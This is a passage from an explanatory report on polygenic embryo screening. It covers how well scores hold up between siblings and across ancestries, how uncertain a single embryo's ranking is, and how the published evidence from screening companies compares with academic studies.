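Even a score free of all these problems would separate siblings less sharply than strangers. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank* puts the genetic variance among siblings at roughly half that of the general population, which the expected-gain formula already includes. For breast cancer, the odds of disease rise by a factor of 1.6 per standard deviation of the score, so patients score about 0.47 standard deviations (the natural logarithm of 1.6) higher than other women on average. The difference between two unrelated women's scores has a standard deviation of 1.41,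 so a patient outscores an unrelated healthy woman about 63% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.63. A patient's sister shares half of the patient's excess on average, which reduces the expected difference to 0.235. The difference between sisters' scores has a standard deviation of 1, so the patient outscores her sister only about 59% of the time.

Partly for this reason, *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, USC Dornsife's article on the study by Turley and colleagues, warns that weak predictors will perform even worse in selecting embryos.

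### How researchers measure the loss

The simplest test compares the two siblings in each family. Orchid writes the model as

Yᵢ₁ − Yᵢ₂ = δ(Xᵢ₁ − Xᵢ₂) + εᵢ

where Y is the trait and X the score of each sibling in family i, and ε is everything the score misses. The number δ is the average difference in the trait for each standard deviation of difference in the score. Researchers compare it with β, the same quantity among unrelated people. If δ/β is 1, the score has lost nothing. If it is 0.5, the expected gain halves and the variance explained falls to a quarter.

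Comparing siblings works well for height but badly for most diseases. In most families neither sibling has the disease, and those families contribute little information, so the estimate of δ is very uncertain. Researchers can get a better estimate by adding the parents' scores to the model. With those held fixed, a child's score varies only with which half of each parent's DNA the child happened to inherit.

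Large databases rarely include the parents' DNA, but the children's DNA reveals part of it. When two siblings have inherited different copies of a stretch of chromosome, their combined DNA reveals more of the parents' DNA than either sibling's does alone. Herasight estimated the missing parental scores using a method of this kind, developed by its team member Alexander Strudwick Young.

### Intelligence and education

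Academic researchers tested polygenic scores in a British twin study, using 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins, who are as genetically similar as ordinary siblings, and 6,972 unrelated people. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive ability and education came from differences between families, according to *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, a summary of the work. Scores for height and body mass index lost less predictive power when used to compare siblings. If that half refers to effect size, the expected gain of 2.8 IQ points from five embryos shrinks to 1.4. If it refers to variance explained, the gain shrinks to about 2.0.

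Herasight's researchers found a much smaller loss for the company's own cognitive score. Among siblings in UK Biobank, the score had a correlation of 0.406 with a 13-question reasoning test when they ignored family, which gives the 16% of variance explained that the company reports. When they compared the siblings within each of 4,642 pairs, the coefficient fell to 0.355, a ratio of 0.88. Squaring 0.355 gives about 12.6%, which is the better figure for a couple choosing among embryos. In a second sample, 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten, the ratio was 0.96, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of a quarter.

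The researchers also corrected for noise in the short reasoning test. People who took it twice got scores that correlated at only 0.607, so part of each result is noise that no genetic score could predict. The standard correction divides 0.355 by the square root of 0.607, which gives 0.456. Combining the two samples gives 0.448. The earlier calculation of IQ gains used this correlation of about 0.45, so those gains already allow for the loss within families.

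The two results may differ because they come from different scores. Herasight excluded data on years of education from its score because education scores are known to predict differences between siblings poorly. Its researchers also built a second score from published association results and say it supports their main conclusions. But the ratio of 0.88 is for Herasight's score, so buyers of another company's IQ prediction can't assume it applies to theirs.

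Outsiders can't check the 16% either. Herasight sells the score, so it withheld the weights and the exact method for building it. All three of the journal's reviewers initially asked for these details, and one recommended rejecting the paper without them. The editors published the study and noted that nobody could independently verify its figures for variance explained.

### Diseases

Genomic Prediction ran the first broad sibling test for diseases, the one behind the median risk reduction of 20% cited earlier. Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, kept the 11,883 pairs of siblings out of the data used to build the scores. Their combined index for the 11 diseases was

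G = Σ Qₖ(Aₖ − Pₖ)

where Pₖ is the person's predicted risk of disease k, Aₖ is the average risk, and Qₖ is the number of years of life the disease typically costs. Someone whose risk is five percentage points below average for a disease that costs ten years gains half a year on the index.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the results for hypertension, high cholesterol, heart disease and both types of diabetes. For melanoma and testicular cancer, the researchers could not distinguish the index from chance, with p-values between 0.35 and 0.5, yet they reported a reduction for all the diseases tested. In the company's later study of 20 diseases, Herasight counted 11 for which the reduction did not differ significantly from zero.

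Volunteers for UK Biobank are also healthier than average. In the sibling sample, 8.0% of the women had had breast cancer, compared with a lifetime risk of 12.3% in the general population, and 7.4% of people had type 2 diabetes, compared with 9.8% in the United States. Treff and colleagues argue that this makes a benefit harder to detect. A more serious limit is that the study tests whether an index does better than chance between siblings, but doesn't measure how much less accurate the scores are between siblings than between strangers.

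Two competitors measured in 2025 how much predictive power the scores lose within families. Moore, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks*, tested Herasight's scores for 17 diseases and found no loss for any except osteoporosis. Their best score, for type 2 diabetes, explained 21% of the variance in liability.

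Two months later, a team that included Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus Genomics, published a similar test of nine scores. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr et al., 2025) used data from 40,872 siblings in 18,840 families. Eight of the nine scores predicted disease about as well within families as in the population, and the type 2 diabetes score explained 22.9% of liability. Orchid also reports that within-family effects for the diseases on its panel match population estimates, though Herasight found published results for only six of Orchid's 12 diseases.

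Competing companies with separately built scores have found no decrease in accuracy when comparing siblings, and each would have had a motive to expose a rival's failure. The finding is probably right for common diseases, but for rarer ones the sample may have been too small to detect a decrease. In one UK Biobank analysis by Herasight's researchers, up to 17,661 groups of siblings included only 461 people with Alzheimer's disease, and most participants were younger than the age at which dementia usually begins.

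Cordogan and colleagues also used a model of embryo selection to calculate that European-ancestry couples with five chromosomally normal embryos could cut the relative risk of the nine diseases by 27–67%. The sibling test supports one of the model's assumptions, that a score keeps its accuracy within a family, but the researchers did not measure whether selection prevented any illnesses.

### Sisters and embryos in Changsha

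The Changsha study, published in September 2026, tested a breast cancer score on sisters and then applied it to real embryos. Wang and colleagues recruited 74 women with breast cancer and 110 unaffected sisters, all Han Chinese and all without a known high-risk mutation. The patients were diagnosed at an average age of 54. The unaffected sisters averaged almost 66, and each was older than her sister had been at diagnosis, which makes it less likely that an unaffected sister would soon develop the disease.

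The AUROC was 0.60 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.68), close to the 0.59 that theory predicts for sisters if the score keeps its full effect within families. A score that had lost half its effect would reach about 0.55, which is also within the interval, so the study is too small to distinguish the two cases. The researchers also seem to have compared all the patients with all the unaffected women, rather than each patient with her own sister, so the comparison mixes differences within families with differences between them.

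Women in the top 10% of scores had 4.07 times the odds of breast cancer, but the abstract gives the interval as 1.55 to 6.33 while the results table gives 1.73 to 9.56. The table lists the abstract's interval beside the top 20%, whose odds ratio was 3.14, so someone probably copied the wrong row. With only 184 women, the top 10% is about 18 people, and either interval allows anything from a modest effect to a very large one.

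For the second part, the researchers scored 1,722 embryos from 310 cycles. The gap between a couple's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryo was typically about 25 percentile points, much smaller than the nearly 60 points that the theory in the previous section predicts for a couple with average scores and five embryos. This may be because the laboratory inferred many of the variants from a genotyping chip, which tends to pull scores towards the average. If so, the study understates how much the embryos differ.

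The parents' scores limit the scores their embryos can have. When both parents were in the top fifth, 71% of their embryos were too, compared with 7% when at least one parent was in the bottom fifth. Choosing by score can find a couple's lowest-risk embryo, but if the couple is high-risk, that embryo may still have a higher risk than a low-risk couple's embryos.

As noted earlier, choosing by score instead of by appearance lowered the chosen embryo's risk percentile by 12 points, or by 10 after the researchers excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes. In most families the chosen embryo stayed in the same broad risk group. For the woman in the earlier example, with a 12% lifetime risk of breast cancer, moving from the 50th to the 40th percentile lowers the predicted risk to about 10.8%. Roughly half of a couple's embryos are male, and a breast cancer score matters very little for them.

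The researchers call the percentile shift a surrogate endpoint, a measurable stand-in for an outcome nobody has observed yet. A shift in the score means less cancer only if the score is accurate for these children and stays accurate throughout their lives.

### Who ran the tests, and who can repeat them

| Test | People compared | Who ran or paid for it | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|---|
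| Treff and colleagues, 11 diseases | 11,883 sibling pairs | Mostly Genomic Prediction staff | UK Biobank |
| Moore and colleagues, 17 diseases | Siblings, with estimated parental scores | Herasight's researchers | Several biobanks, including UK Biobank and FinnGen in Finland |
| Herasight's cognitive score | 4,642 and 736 sibling pairs | Herasight, which employed all the researchers | UK Biobank and an American study of child development |
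| Cordogan and colleagues, nine diseases | 40,872 siblings | A team including Nucleus's founder | Association results from about 1.5 million people |
| Wang and colleagues, breast cancer | 184 sisters | CITIC Group and two Hunan provincial funders | The researchers' own records, which they share on reasonable request |

Companies that sell screening ran every large disease test in the table. The Changsha researchers, whose study is by far the smallest, declared no conflicts of interest, although their hospital shares part of its name with CITIC Group.

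Academic geneticists can apply to use UK Biobank, so they could repeat much of the companies' work if they had the weights. Nucleus described its Origin predictors as open-weight in the month the preprint by Cordogan and colleagues appeared. If those are the same scores, any group with access to sibling data can test them, but nobody can do that with Herasight's cognitive score.

### The case for sibling tests

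Defenders of screening consider sibling comparisons much stronger evidence than critics do. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so comparing siblings resembles a randomised trial of genetic variants. Siblings share their parents' income, neighbourhood and ancestry, so these can't explain why the sibling with the higher diabetes score gets diabetes more often. Herasight argues that, genetically, predicting the difference between two siblings is exactly like predicting the difference between two embryos.

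Comparing adult siblings also avoids waiting for screened children to grow old, since many siblings in existing databases have already had heart attacks. Researchers can use sibling data to answer the objection that a score merely measures social advantage, and to check whether choosing against one disease raises the risk of another. In the 2020 test, siblings with the better index did not have higher rates of any of the 11 diseases.

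If a score predicts differences in type 2 diabetes between siblings across thousands of pairs, some of its variants affect diabetes or sit close to variants that do. Embryos inherit these variants in the same random way that siblings do.

### What adult siblings cannot show

Comparing adult siblings shows only what the variants did in the past. Two sisters born in the 1950s grew up with the food, cigarettes and medicine of their time, so comparing them removes the effects of differences between homes, but not the effects of the era. In *Want a tall, smart child?* (2026), Polyakov, a Melbourne fertility specialist, points out that the scores are based on people now in their 50s and 60s, whose diets, schooling and health care differed from those of children born today.

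The parents in sibling databases also didn't know their children's scores. None of these databases includes parents who chose an embryo for its predicted IQ, and those parents may expect more of the child or worry more because they know its score.

A registry of screened children could eventually show if the predictions are wrong, though critics also object that nobody can test them by experiment, a point recorded in *PEStimate*, a paper on predicting children's disease risk after screening. Progress Educational Trust's *The clinical applicability of polygenic scores in PGT* argues that events could never definitively validate or refute a score, since a child can fall ill even if the low predicted risk was correct. That reasoning applies only to a single child. Across thousands of children, if those with a predicted risk of 10% develop the disease 20% of the time, the predictions are wrong.

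### Clinical validity and clinical utility

Medical geneticists distinguish clinical validity from clinical utility, which buyers can easily confuse. *Prenatal genomics and autism*, a review of prenatal testing, defines validity as whether a score is reliably associated with the outcome, and utility as whether using the score improves decisions or outcomes. Sibling tests provide evidence of validity, and for several common diseases that evidence is now fairly good. Evidence of utility would have to come from comparing couples who used the scores with similar couples who did not.

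A valid score may be of little use if a couple has few embryos to choose from, or if the predicted trait matters less to the child than the parents expect. Among UK Biobank siblings, Herasight's researchers found that each additional standard deviation in the cognitive score was associated with 0.154 standard deviations more education and 0.104 standard deviations more family income. They found no significant association with general happiness or job satisfaction, but they note that the sample may have been too small to detect one.

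Polyakov and Genia Rozen, both at the University of Melbourne, assessed embryo scores with the framework that doctors use for any medical screening test. It usually asks whether the test predicts the disease accurately, whether acting on the result helps, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Polyakov says the scores do poorly because the predictions are extremely uncertain and, for late-onset diseases, researchers can't examine the benefit until the outcomes are known decades from now. He puts the modelled gains at perhaps a few IQ points and 1–3 cm of height, and calls them vanishingly small.

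Some parents would not call 3 cm vanishingly small, and relative reductions in disease risk can be substantial, so the objection about size is partly a matter of taste. The lack of outcome data is a stronger objection, because even much more accurate scores would not resolve it. The group had reached a similar view before the recent sibling tests. In *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection*, Polyakov, Amor and colleagues (2022) judged that the method was not ready for use and that few data supported its utility. The newer tests have strengthened the evidence of validity but add no evidence of utility.

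Polyakov also warns that selecting for educational achievement might raise the risk of bipolar disorder, because one variant can affect several traits. The evidence doesn't settle this. Genomic Prediction's 11 diseases included no psychiatric ones. Herasight's researchers checked their cognitive score against 20 psychological traits and found mostly favourable links, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. But they compared unrelated children rather than siblings, and the children were nine or ten, too young for most cases of bipolar disorder to have appeared.

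The harms Polyakov lists are easier to observe than the benefits. IVF raises the risk of high blood pressure in pregnancy and of preterm birth, and taking cells from the embryo may also affect the pregnancy. He concludes that fertile couples who start IVF only for the scores reduce their chance of having a healthy baby. That objection is much weaker for couples who need IVF anyway.

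## For which populations do the scores work worse, and why?

The large sibling tests relied mainly on UK Biobank, where at least three-quarters of the volunteers are white British. Scores lose accuracy in populations other than the one they were built on, and the share that remains is called portability. On average, the loss is largest for people of African ancestry, smaller for East Asians and smaller still for South Asians. For couples of mixed ancestry, the loss is usually in between, but researchers have tested the scores least in such families.

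### Who is in the data

Most participants in association studies have European ancestry. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that people of other ancestries make up less than 14% of participants. Recent recruitment has mostly added Asian participants, so African and Latin American populations remain heavily underrepresented.

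The largest recent studies have more diverse ancestry. The body mass index scores in *Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (2025) use data from up to 5.1 million people, of whom 71.1% had European ancestry, 8.4% East Asian, 4.6% African and 1.5% South Asian. A preprint, *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes* (2025), used data from 360,000 patients and 1.8 million others, 41% of them non-European. Few diseases have comparable data. For its cognitive score, Herasight ran its own association studies only on UK Biobank volunteers of European ancestry.

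### A decline without a border

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, built scores for 84 traits from 371,018 white British volunteers and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. They represented each person's genome as a point with 20 coordinates that capture the main patterns of ancestry, and measured its distance from the centre of the British group. The estimated accuracy of a person's score fell as this distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the traits.

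Accuracy fell gradually with genetic distance from the training group, even within populations that geneticists usually treat as uniform. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, that most distant tenth had the same estimated accuracy as the closest tenth of Hispanic Americans. About 6% of people in the biobank fitted none of the standard ancestry groups, and the scores' estimated accuracy for height in this group ranged from 0.63 down to 0.21. In a simulation with scores trained on 5,000 people of Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry, accuracy also fell with distance from that group.

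These accuracies are theoretical upper limits, because the formula assumes that a variant has the same effect in everyone. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, compared predictions with the measured traits of 69,500 people. When they grouped people by distance, accuracy for height fell almost steadily, but distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual errors. One person's error depends mostly on everything the score leaves out, so even a large fall in average accuracy explains little of the difference between individuals.

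For white blood cell counts, by contrast, accuracy dropped almost to zero at a short distance from the training group. When the researchers re-estimated the markers' effects on one type of white cell in people fairly close to that group, 31.7% of the effects were in the opposite direction, compared with 9.6% for a blood fat. The researchers suspect that variants affecting immunity change quickly as populations are exposed to different infections.

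### How much accuracy is left

Alemu and colleagues tested scores for 47 traits in UK Biobank, using weights from European-ancestry studies. They divided the variance each score explained in another group by the variance it explained in Europeans. The table gives the averages of these ratios. It also includes results for five smoking and drinking traits from an American database, reported in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*.

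| Share of variance explained, relative to Europeans | South Asian | East Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 47 traits | 54% | 31% | 28% |
| Blood measurements | 65% | 62% | 36% |
| Cognition and education | 43% | 15% | 12% |
| Substance use | not given | 22.5% | 3.8% |

The first row comes from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 51%, 37% and 24%. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (Oselu, Isewon and colleagues, 2026) cites a loss of roughly 80% in African-ancestry groups from two other large analyses.

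Scores for cognition and education do worst here, as they did between siblings, perhaps partly for the same reason. Weights that reflect upbringing or choice of partner in Britain may not apply elsewhere. Alemu and colleagues tested this with weights from within-family studies, which remove those influences. For body mass index in people of African ancestry, the family-based score kept 34% of its accuracy and the standard score kept 5%. Most of the other differences were too uncertain to interpret.

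More diverse data help some groups much more than others. The body mass index score built from 5.1 million people explained 17.6% of the variance in UK Biobank Europeans and 16% in East Asian Americans, but only 2.2% in rural Ugandans. A single accuracy figure for "African ancestry" can also be misleading. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations*, which used data from South Africa, Uganda and Britain, reports differences in accuracy among African ancestries as large as those between continents outside Africa.

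### Why a marker stops working

Most variants in a score are only markers for a nearby causal variant. If the correlation between the two is 0.9 in Britain, the marker captures 81% (0.9²) of the variance that the causal variant explains. If the correlation is 0.5 in another population, the marker captures 25%, even if the causal variant has the same effect in both.

The pairings between markers and harmful variants differ among populations because of human history. Modern humans originated in Africa, and the small groups that left carried only part of its genetic diversity. Old combinations of neighbouring variants have had longer to break up in African populations, so a marker there tends to predict its neighbours over a shorter stretch of DNA. Parents pass a marker and its neighbours to an embryo together, but which version of the marker sits beside the harmful variant depends on the parents'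 ancestry. Even a perfect reading of the embryo's genome therefore doesn't solve the problem.

How much a variant adds to the variance in a population also depends on how common it is. A variant with effect β and frequency p contributes 2p(1 − p)β², which is 0.48β² at a frequency of 40% and 0.095β² at 5%, about a fifth as much. When a variant is rare, few parents carry exactly one copy, so their embryos seldom differ in it.

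Some important variants are missing from the score. One that strongly affects the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is common in people of African ancestry but too rare in the British training data to be included. In the Los Angeles biobank, people genetically further from the British group had slightly lower neutrophil counts, but their scores predicted higher ones.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* that differences in which variants are inherited together, and in how common they are, explain 70–80% of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. Across a wider range of traits, Alemu and colleagues estimated that these differences explain 82% of the loss for people of African ancestry, but only 34% for East Asians and 25% for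 South Asians. The rest must have other causes, such as variants whose effects depend on diet or other parts of the environment.

### Recentring a score does not make it more accurate

Average scores differ between populations, often for reasons unrelated to risk. In Ding and colleagues' data, the score rose or fell with genetic distance for 82 of the 84 traits, and for 30 of those the trait itself moved in the opposite direction. Without a correction, an embryo with an average score for its population would be placed in the 84th percentile of risk if that population's average were one standard deviation above the British average.

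To correct for differences in average score between ancestry groups, the laboratory recentres each score by subtracting the average for people with similar ancestry, and usually divides the result by their standard deviation. An embryo with an average score for its ancestry then falls at the 50th percentile, as it should. But the laboratory makes the same adjustment to every embryo. If embryos A and B score 0.25 and 0.07 and the group average is 0.10, subtracting the average gives 0.15 and −0.03. The gap is still 0.18, A still ranks above B, and there is no more evidence for that ranking than before.

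Companies also have to adjust how strongly the score affects the predicted risk. In the earlier breast cancer example, the odds rose 1.6-fold per standard deviation of the score, so embryos one standard deviation above and below average had risks of 17.9% and 7.9%. If the true factor in the parents' population is 1.3, the risks are 15.1% and 9.5%. A company that recentred the scores but still used 1.6 would get the average risk about right but report nearly double the true difference between the embryos.

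Researchers need better weights to recover the lost accuracy. Some methods fit several populations at once, using each population's own pattern of correlation between neighbouring variants and sharing information where the effects agree. Herasight gives more weight to variants with known biological functions, which are more likely to be causal and therefore to predict traits across populations. Orchid's *Improved Polygenic Prediction with Multi-Ancestry and Multi-Trait GWAS Data* describes adding association studies of non-European populations and of related traits. These methods help, but *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations*, a 2026 review, cautions that the losses are so large that a modest improvement may not matter clinically.

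### What the loss costs a couple

The expected gain is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so halving the variance explained leaves 71% of the gain. The table shows the effect for a couple with five embryos, starting from a polygenic score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ and another that explains 10% of the variance in liability to a disease affecting 5% of people.

| Share of variance explained that survives | Share of gain that survives | IQ gain | Disease risk after choosing the lowest score | Couples screened per case prevented |
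|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.8 points | 2.7% | about 43 |
| 50% | 71% | 2.0 points | 3.3% | about 58 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 points | 3.7% | about 80 |
| 12% | 35% | 1.0 point | 4.1% | about 112 |

The second row is close to the South Asian average in UK Biobank, and the third is close to the African average. The last row matches the African figure for cognition and education. All the rows are based on the assumption that accuracy falls as much for comparisons between siblings as for comparisons between strangers, which hardly anyone has tested outside European populations.

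### What the companies publish

Herasight has published the most detail. Its preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that the score kept 64% of its correlation with test results among Black American children, and the journal version reports 66%. Squaring these figures shows that it kept 41–44% of the variance explained. This is much higher than the 12% Alemu and colleagues found for cognition and education, perhaps because Herasight used a different method, or because many Black Americans also have European ancestors. If the correlation is 0.45 in Europeans, the expected gain from choosing among five embryos would fall from 5.6 IQ points to about 3.6.

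The journal version also gives 89% for Hispanic children, 88% for South Asians and 59% for East Asians. The last two figures are almost useless because they come from only 42 South Asian and 136 East Asian children, with standard errors of 41 and 23 percentage points. The children in these comparisons were not siblings, and the company's sibling test covered only children of European ancestry.

For its 17 disease scores, Herasight measured how much accuracy declines across eight ancestry groups and adjusted its predictions accordingly. It says its rivals have published nothing comparable. Orchid instead reports a result to customers of non-European descent only if people above the 97th percentile have at least twice the odds of the disease. Orchid calls this a strict accuracy requirement, but a score would pass if the odds of disease rose by a factor of about 1.36 per standard deviation.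 Such a score would have an AUROC of only about 0.59, even among unrelated people.

Nucleus Genomics provides the least information about how its scores perform across ancestries. The company announced that its models forecast risk "across diverse ancestries", but *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, which its founder co-wrote, models the risk reductions for couples of European ancestry. For other ancestries, the abstract reports only that the scores "maintained significant statistical power". In a large enough sample, a score that has lost most of its accuracy can still be statistically significant.

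Wang and colleagues also tested the European-derived breast cancer score on the sisters in Changsha. Its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.60 for the version tuned to East Asian women, but the sample was too small to confirm a difference. The European-derived score did about as well as theory predicts for European sisters, so European-derived scores for breast cancer may work fairly well in East Asian women.

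### Couples of mixed ancestry

If one parent is Han Chinese and the other British, each contributes about half of the differences between their embryos, so the expected gain should fall roughly midway between the figures for the two populations. If the score kept 59% of its correlation in East Asians, this couple would keep about 80% of the gain expected for two British parents.

The problem is harder when a parent's chromosomes contain segments from different ancestries, as is common among African Americans and Latin Americans. One embryo may inherit a European segment where its sibling inherits an African one, and the score's weights suit the European segment better. If the score's average differs between the two ancestries for reasons unrelated to risk, embryos can also move up or down the ranking because they inherited more of one ancestry. Shifting the whole family's scores by a single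 number can't correct this. Some newer methods weight each variant by the ancestry of the segment it sits on, but they need a reliable map of ancestry along each parent's chromosomes.

Researchers often leave out families of mixed ancestry. Alemu and colleagues omitted Latin American ancestry because its mixtures were too complex, and Herasight excluded children with more than one reported ancestry from its sample of American siblings. Among studies that include mixed ancestry, *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* notes that accuracy in US Latinos depends on how closely their ancestry matches the training group. Ding and colleagues add that a single accuracy figure for all African Americans is too high for those with a large share of African ancestry.

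### Age, sex and income

Accuracy also varies among people with the same ancestry. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* shows, with UK Biobank data, that accuracy can depend on the age, sex and socio-economic status of the people in both the original association study and the group tested. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that average prediction errors grew steadily with neighbourhood deprivation for 11 of their 15 traits, and that for most traits deprivation explained more of the variation in errors than genetic distance did.

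A score can explain less of the variance in a trait without reducing the average gain from choosing an embryo. Suppose a height score accounts for 10 of the 100 units of variance. If harsher conditions add 50 units of environmental variance, the score explains 6.7% instead of 10%, but choosing the top-scored embryo still adds the same number of centimetres on average. The gain shrinks only if the variants have weaker effects or the markers track them less well.

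Couples who can pay for screening are likely to raise their children in comfortable homes, and UK Biobank's volunteers are also wealthier than average, so differences in accuracy by income may not affect most buyers. Age is a bigger problem for disease scores because companies often report lifetime risk, and a score that works best at 50 could mislead parents about their child's risk of illness at 80.

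### Unequal products at the same price

Defenders of screening reply that a weaker score still gives some benefit, and for some diseases their case is strong. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one population and 10% of another, and the score explains 5% of liability in the first and 10% in the second. With five embryos, choosing the one with the lowest score cuts the risk by 4.9 percentage points in the first population and 4.1 in the second. Type 2 diabetes, which is often more common in non-European populations, may fit this pattern. Herasight calculates that if both parents have it, choosing among ten embryos would cut their child's risk by 12–20 percentage points depending on ancestry, with similar relative reductions across groups. These are modelled results for the company's most accurate score and for families at very high risk, so they are weak evidence about the other diseases it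 screens for.

The objection is that couples pay the same for much less benefit when the score is less accurate for them. At Nucleus's 2025 price of $8,999, screening enough couples to prevent one case of the 5% disease would cost about $390,000 if the score kept all its accuracy, and about $720,000 if it kept a quarter. These figures exclude the cost of IVF and any benefit from screening for other diseases. Capalbo and colleagues list lower utility for people of non-European ancestry among the main societal harms of screening. *Prenatal genomics and autism* makes a similar point about scores in pregnancy, where biased data would turn an inequity in research into one in clinical care.

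Refusing to sell the test to non-European couples would deny them even its smaller benefit, and it would be odd to protect them from a choice that everyone else may make. Charging them the same price is harder to defend. A company that knows its score provides half the benefit in one population can charge less there, or at least promise only the risk reduction expected for that population.

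## How certain is one embryo's place in the ranking?

The accuracy figures so far are averages over thousands of people. A couple with a handful of embryos also needs to know how likely the embryo ranked first is to really be better than the one ranked second. Even a strong score puts two embryos in the right order for a trait only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Suppose a score explains 16% of the variance in IQ, among siblings as well as among strangers, and siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5. The score's correlation with IQ is then √0.16, or 0.4. Brothers and sisters have half the variance of strangers in both their scores and their IQs, so the difference between two siblings' scores also correlates at 0.4 with the difference between their IQs. Two normally distributed differences with correlation ρ point the same way with probability

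½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

which is 63% for a correlation of 0.4. If the score explains 5% of the variance, the chance is 57%, and for a height score that explains 41% it is 72%.

The chance also depends on how far apart the two scores are. The table gives the gap in population standard deviations of the score, so the gap between an embryo at the 50th percentile and one at the 84th is 1.

| Gap between two embryos' scores | Chance the order is right, 5% of variance explained | Chance the order is right, 16% of variance explained |
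|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 59% |
| 1 | 59% | 67% |
| 2 | 68% | 81% |

With the stronger score, a gap of 1 means an expected difference of 6 IQ points, but the actual difference has a standard deviation of almost 14 points. Choosing the top-scored of five embryos adds about 4.9 points on average, but that embryo would have the highest IQ of the five only about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

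Disease scores are also more informative about groups than about individuals. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* analysed 926 published scores for 310 diseases, setting each cut-off so that the score wrongly flagged 5% of the people who stayed healthy. At these cut-offs, the median score flagged only 11% of the people who became ill. For coronary artery disease, the odds of becoming ill within ten years were 1 to 8 for a flagged adult, against 1 to 19 for adults in general. Flagged adults therefore had roughly twice the average risk, but eight out of nine would not develop the disease in that time.

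### Uncertain weights

Some of this uncertainty comes from the weights, which researchers can only estimate. *Large uncertainty in individual polygenic risk score estimation impacts PRS-based risk stratification* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together, only one of which affects the trait. In simulated studies of 100,000 people, the variant with no effect looked like the stronger one 12–30% of the time, depending on how large the real effect was. A person who carries one variant without the other will get a different score depending on which one the analyst picked.

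The researchers then measured the combined effect of such errors across a whole genome. They trained scores for 13 traits on data from 250,000 white British volunteers. For each trait, they drew 500 sets of weights, all plausible given the data, and used every set to score more than 21,000 other volunteers. The spread of a person's 500 scores gives an interval for their true genetic value, which is the score they would have if every weight were exactly right.

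The intervals were very wide. A person whose score was at the 90th percentile could have a true rank anywhere from the 34th to the 99th. Two sets of weights drawn from the same data ranked people quite differently, and the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.25 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Among people in the top tenth of scores, only 0.8% (according to the abstract) or 1.8% (according to the results section) had an interval wholly within the top tenth. It is easier to be sure that someone is not at high risk. About a third of the people below the cut-off had intervals entirely below it.

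These intervals are probably too narrow. In simulations where the training data lacked about 70% of the variants that affected the trait, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. They also cover only the genetic contribution to the trait, so the uncertainty about the trait itself is larger.

Ding and colleagues also derived a formula for the average uncertainty. If common variants account for a share h² of the variance in a trait, M variants affect it and N people took part in the association study, the variance of the error in a person's score is about

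1 / (1/h² + N/M)

For a trait with h² of 0.5 and 50,000 relevant variants, a study of 250,000 people leaves a typical error of 0.38 standard deviations of the trait. A study of a million people would reduce it to 0.21. The formula slightly understates the error when only some variants matter, because it ignores the difficulty of separating the effects of neighbouring variants.

Ranking sibling embryos by score is no more reliable than ranking strangers. An error in the weight of a variant that both siblings carry cancels out, but the true difference between siblings is also smaller, by the same factor on average. With the uncertainty that the researchers measured for height, ranking two siblings by score would put them in the right genetic order about 76% of the time. For body mass index, which more variants influence, the figure is 68%.

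These percentages shouldn't be combined with the 63% for IQ. Researchers measure variance explained with the estimated weights, so the 63% already accounts for errors in those weights. More data would improve that figure.

### Two good scores can disagree

The choice of model adds further uncertainty. Clifton, Collister and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing agreement between different polygenic risk scores in the UK Biobank*, compared two recently published scores for each of breast cancer, hypertension and dementia. The two scores in each pair had almost the same AUROC, yet at least 20% of the variants in the older score had no match or close neighbour in the newer one. Scores that perform equally well across a population can therefore use different variants, and may give the same person different results. Abramowitz and colleagues, in *JAMA*, found people whom one heart-disease score ranked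 high and another ranked low.

Two companies' scores can rank the same embryos differently even if neither company has made a mistake. How often this happens depends on how strongly the scores agree about differences between siblings. If those differences correlate at 0.8, the scores will put one pair of embryos in five in opposite orders. If they correlate at 0.5, it will be one pair in three.

The model also affects how large the predicted differences are. *Polygenic prediction of coronary heart disease among 130,000 Mexican adults* tested eight published scores, which used from 44 to almost 6.5 million variants. All eight predicted heart disease, but the odds rose by a factor of 1.05 per standard deviation with the weakest score and 1.29 with the strongest. If an embryo with an average score has a 10% risk, embryos one standard deviation above and below average have predicted risks of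 12.5% and 7.9% with the strongest score, but 10.4% and 9.6% with the weakest.

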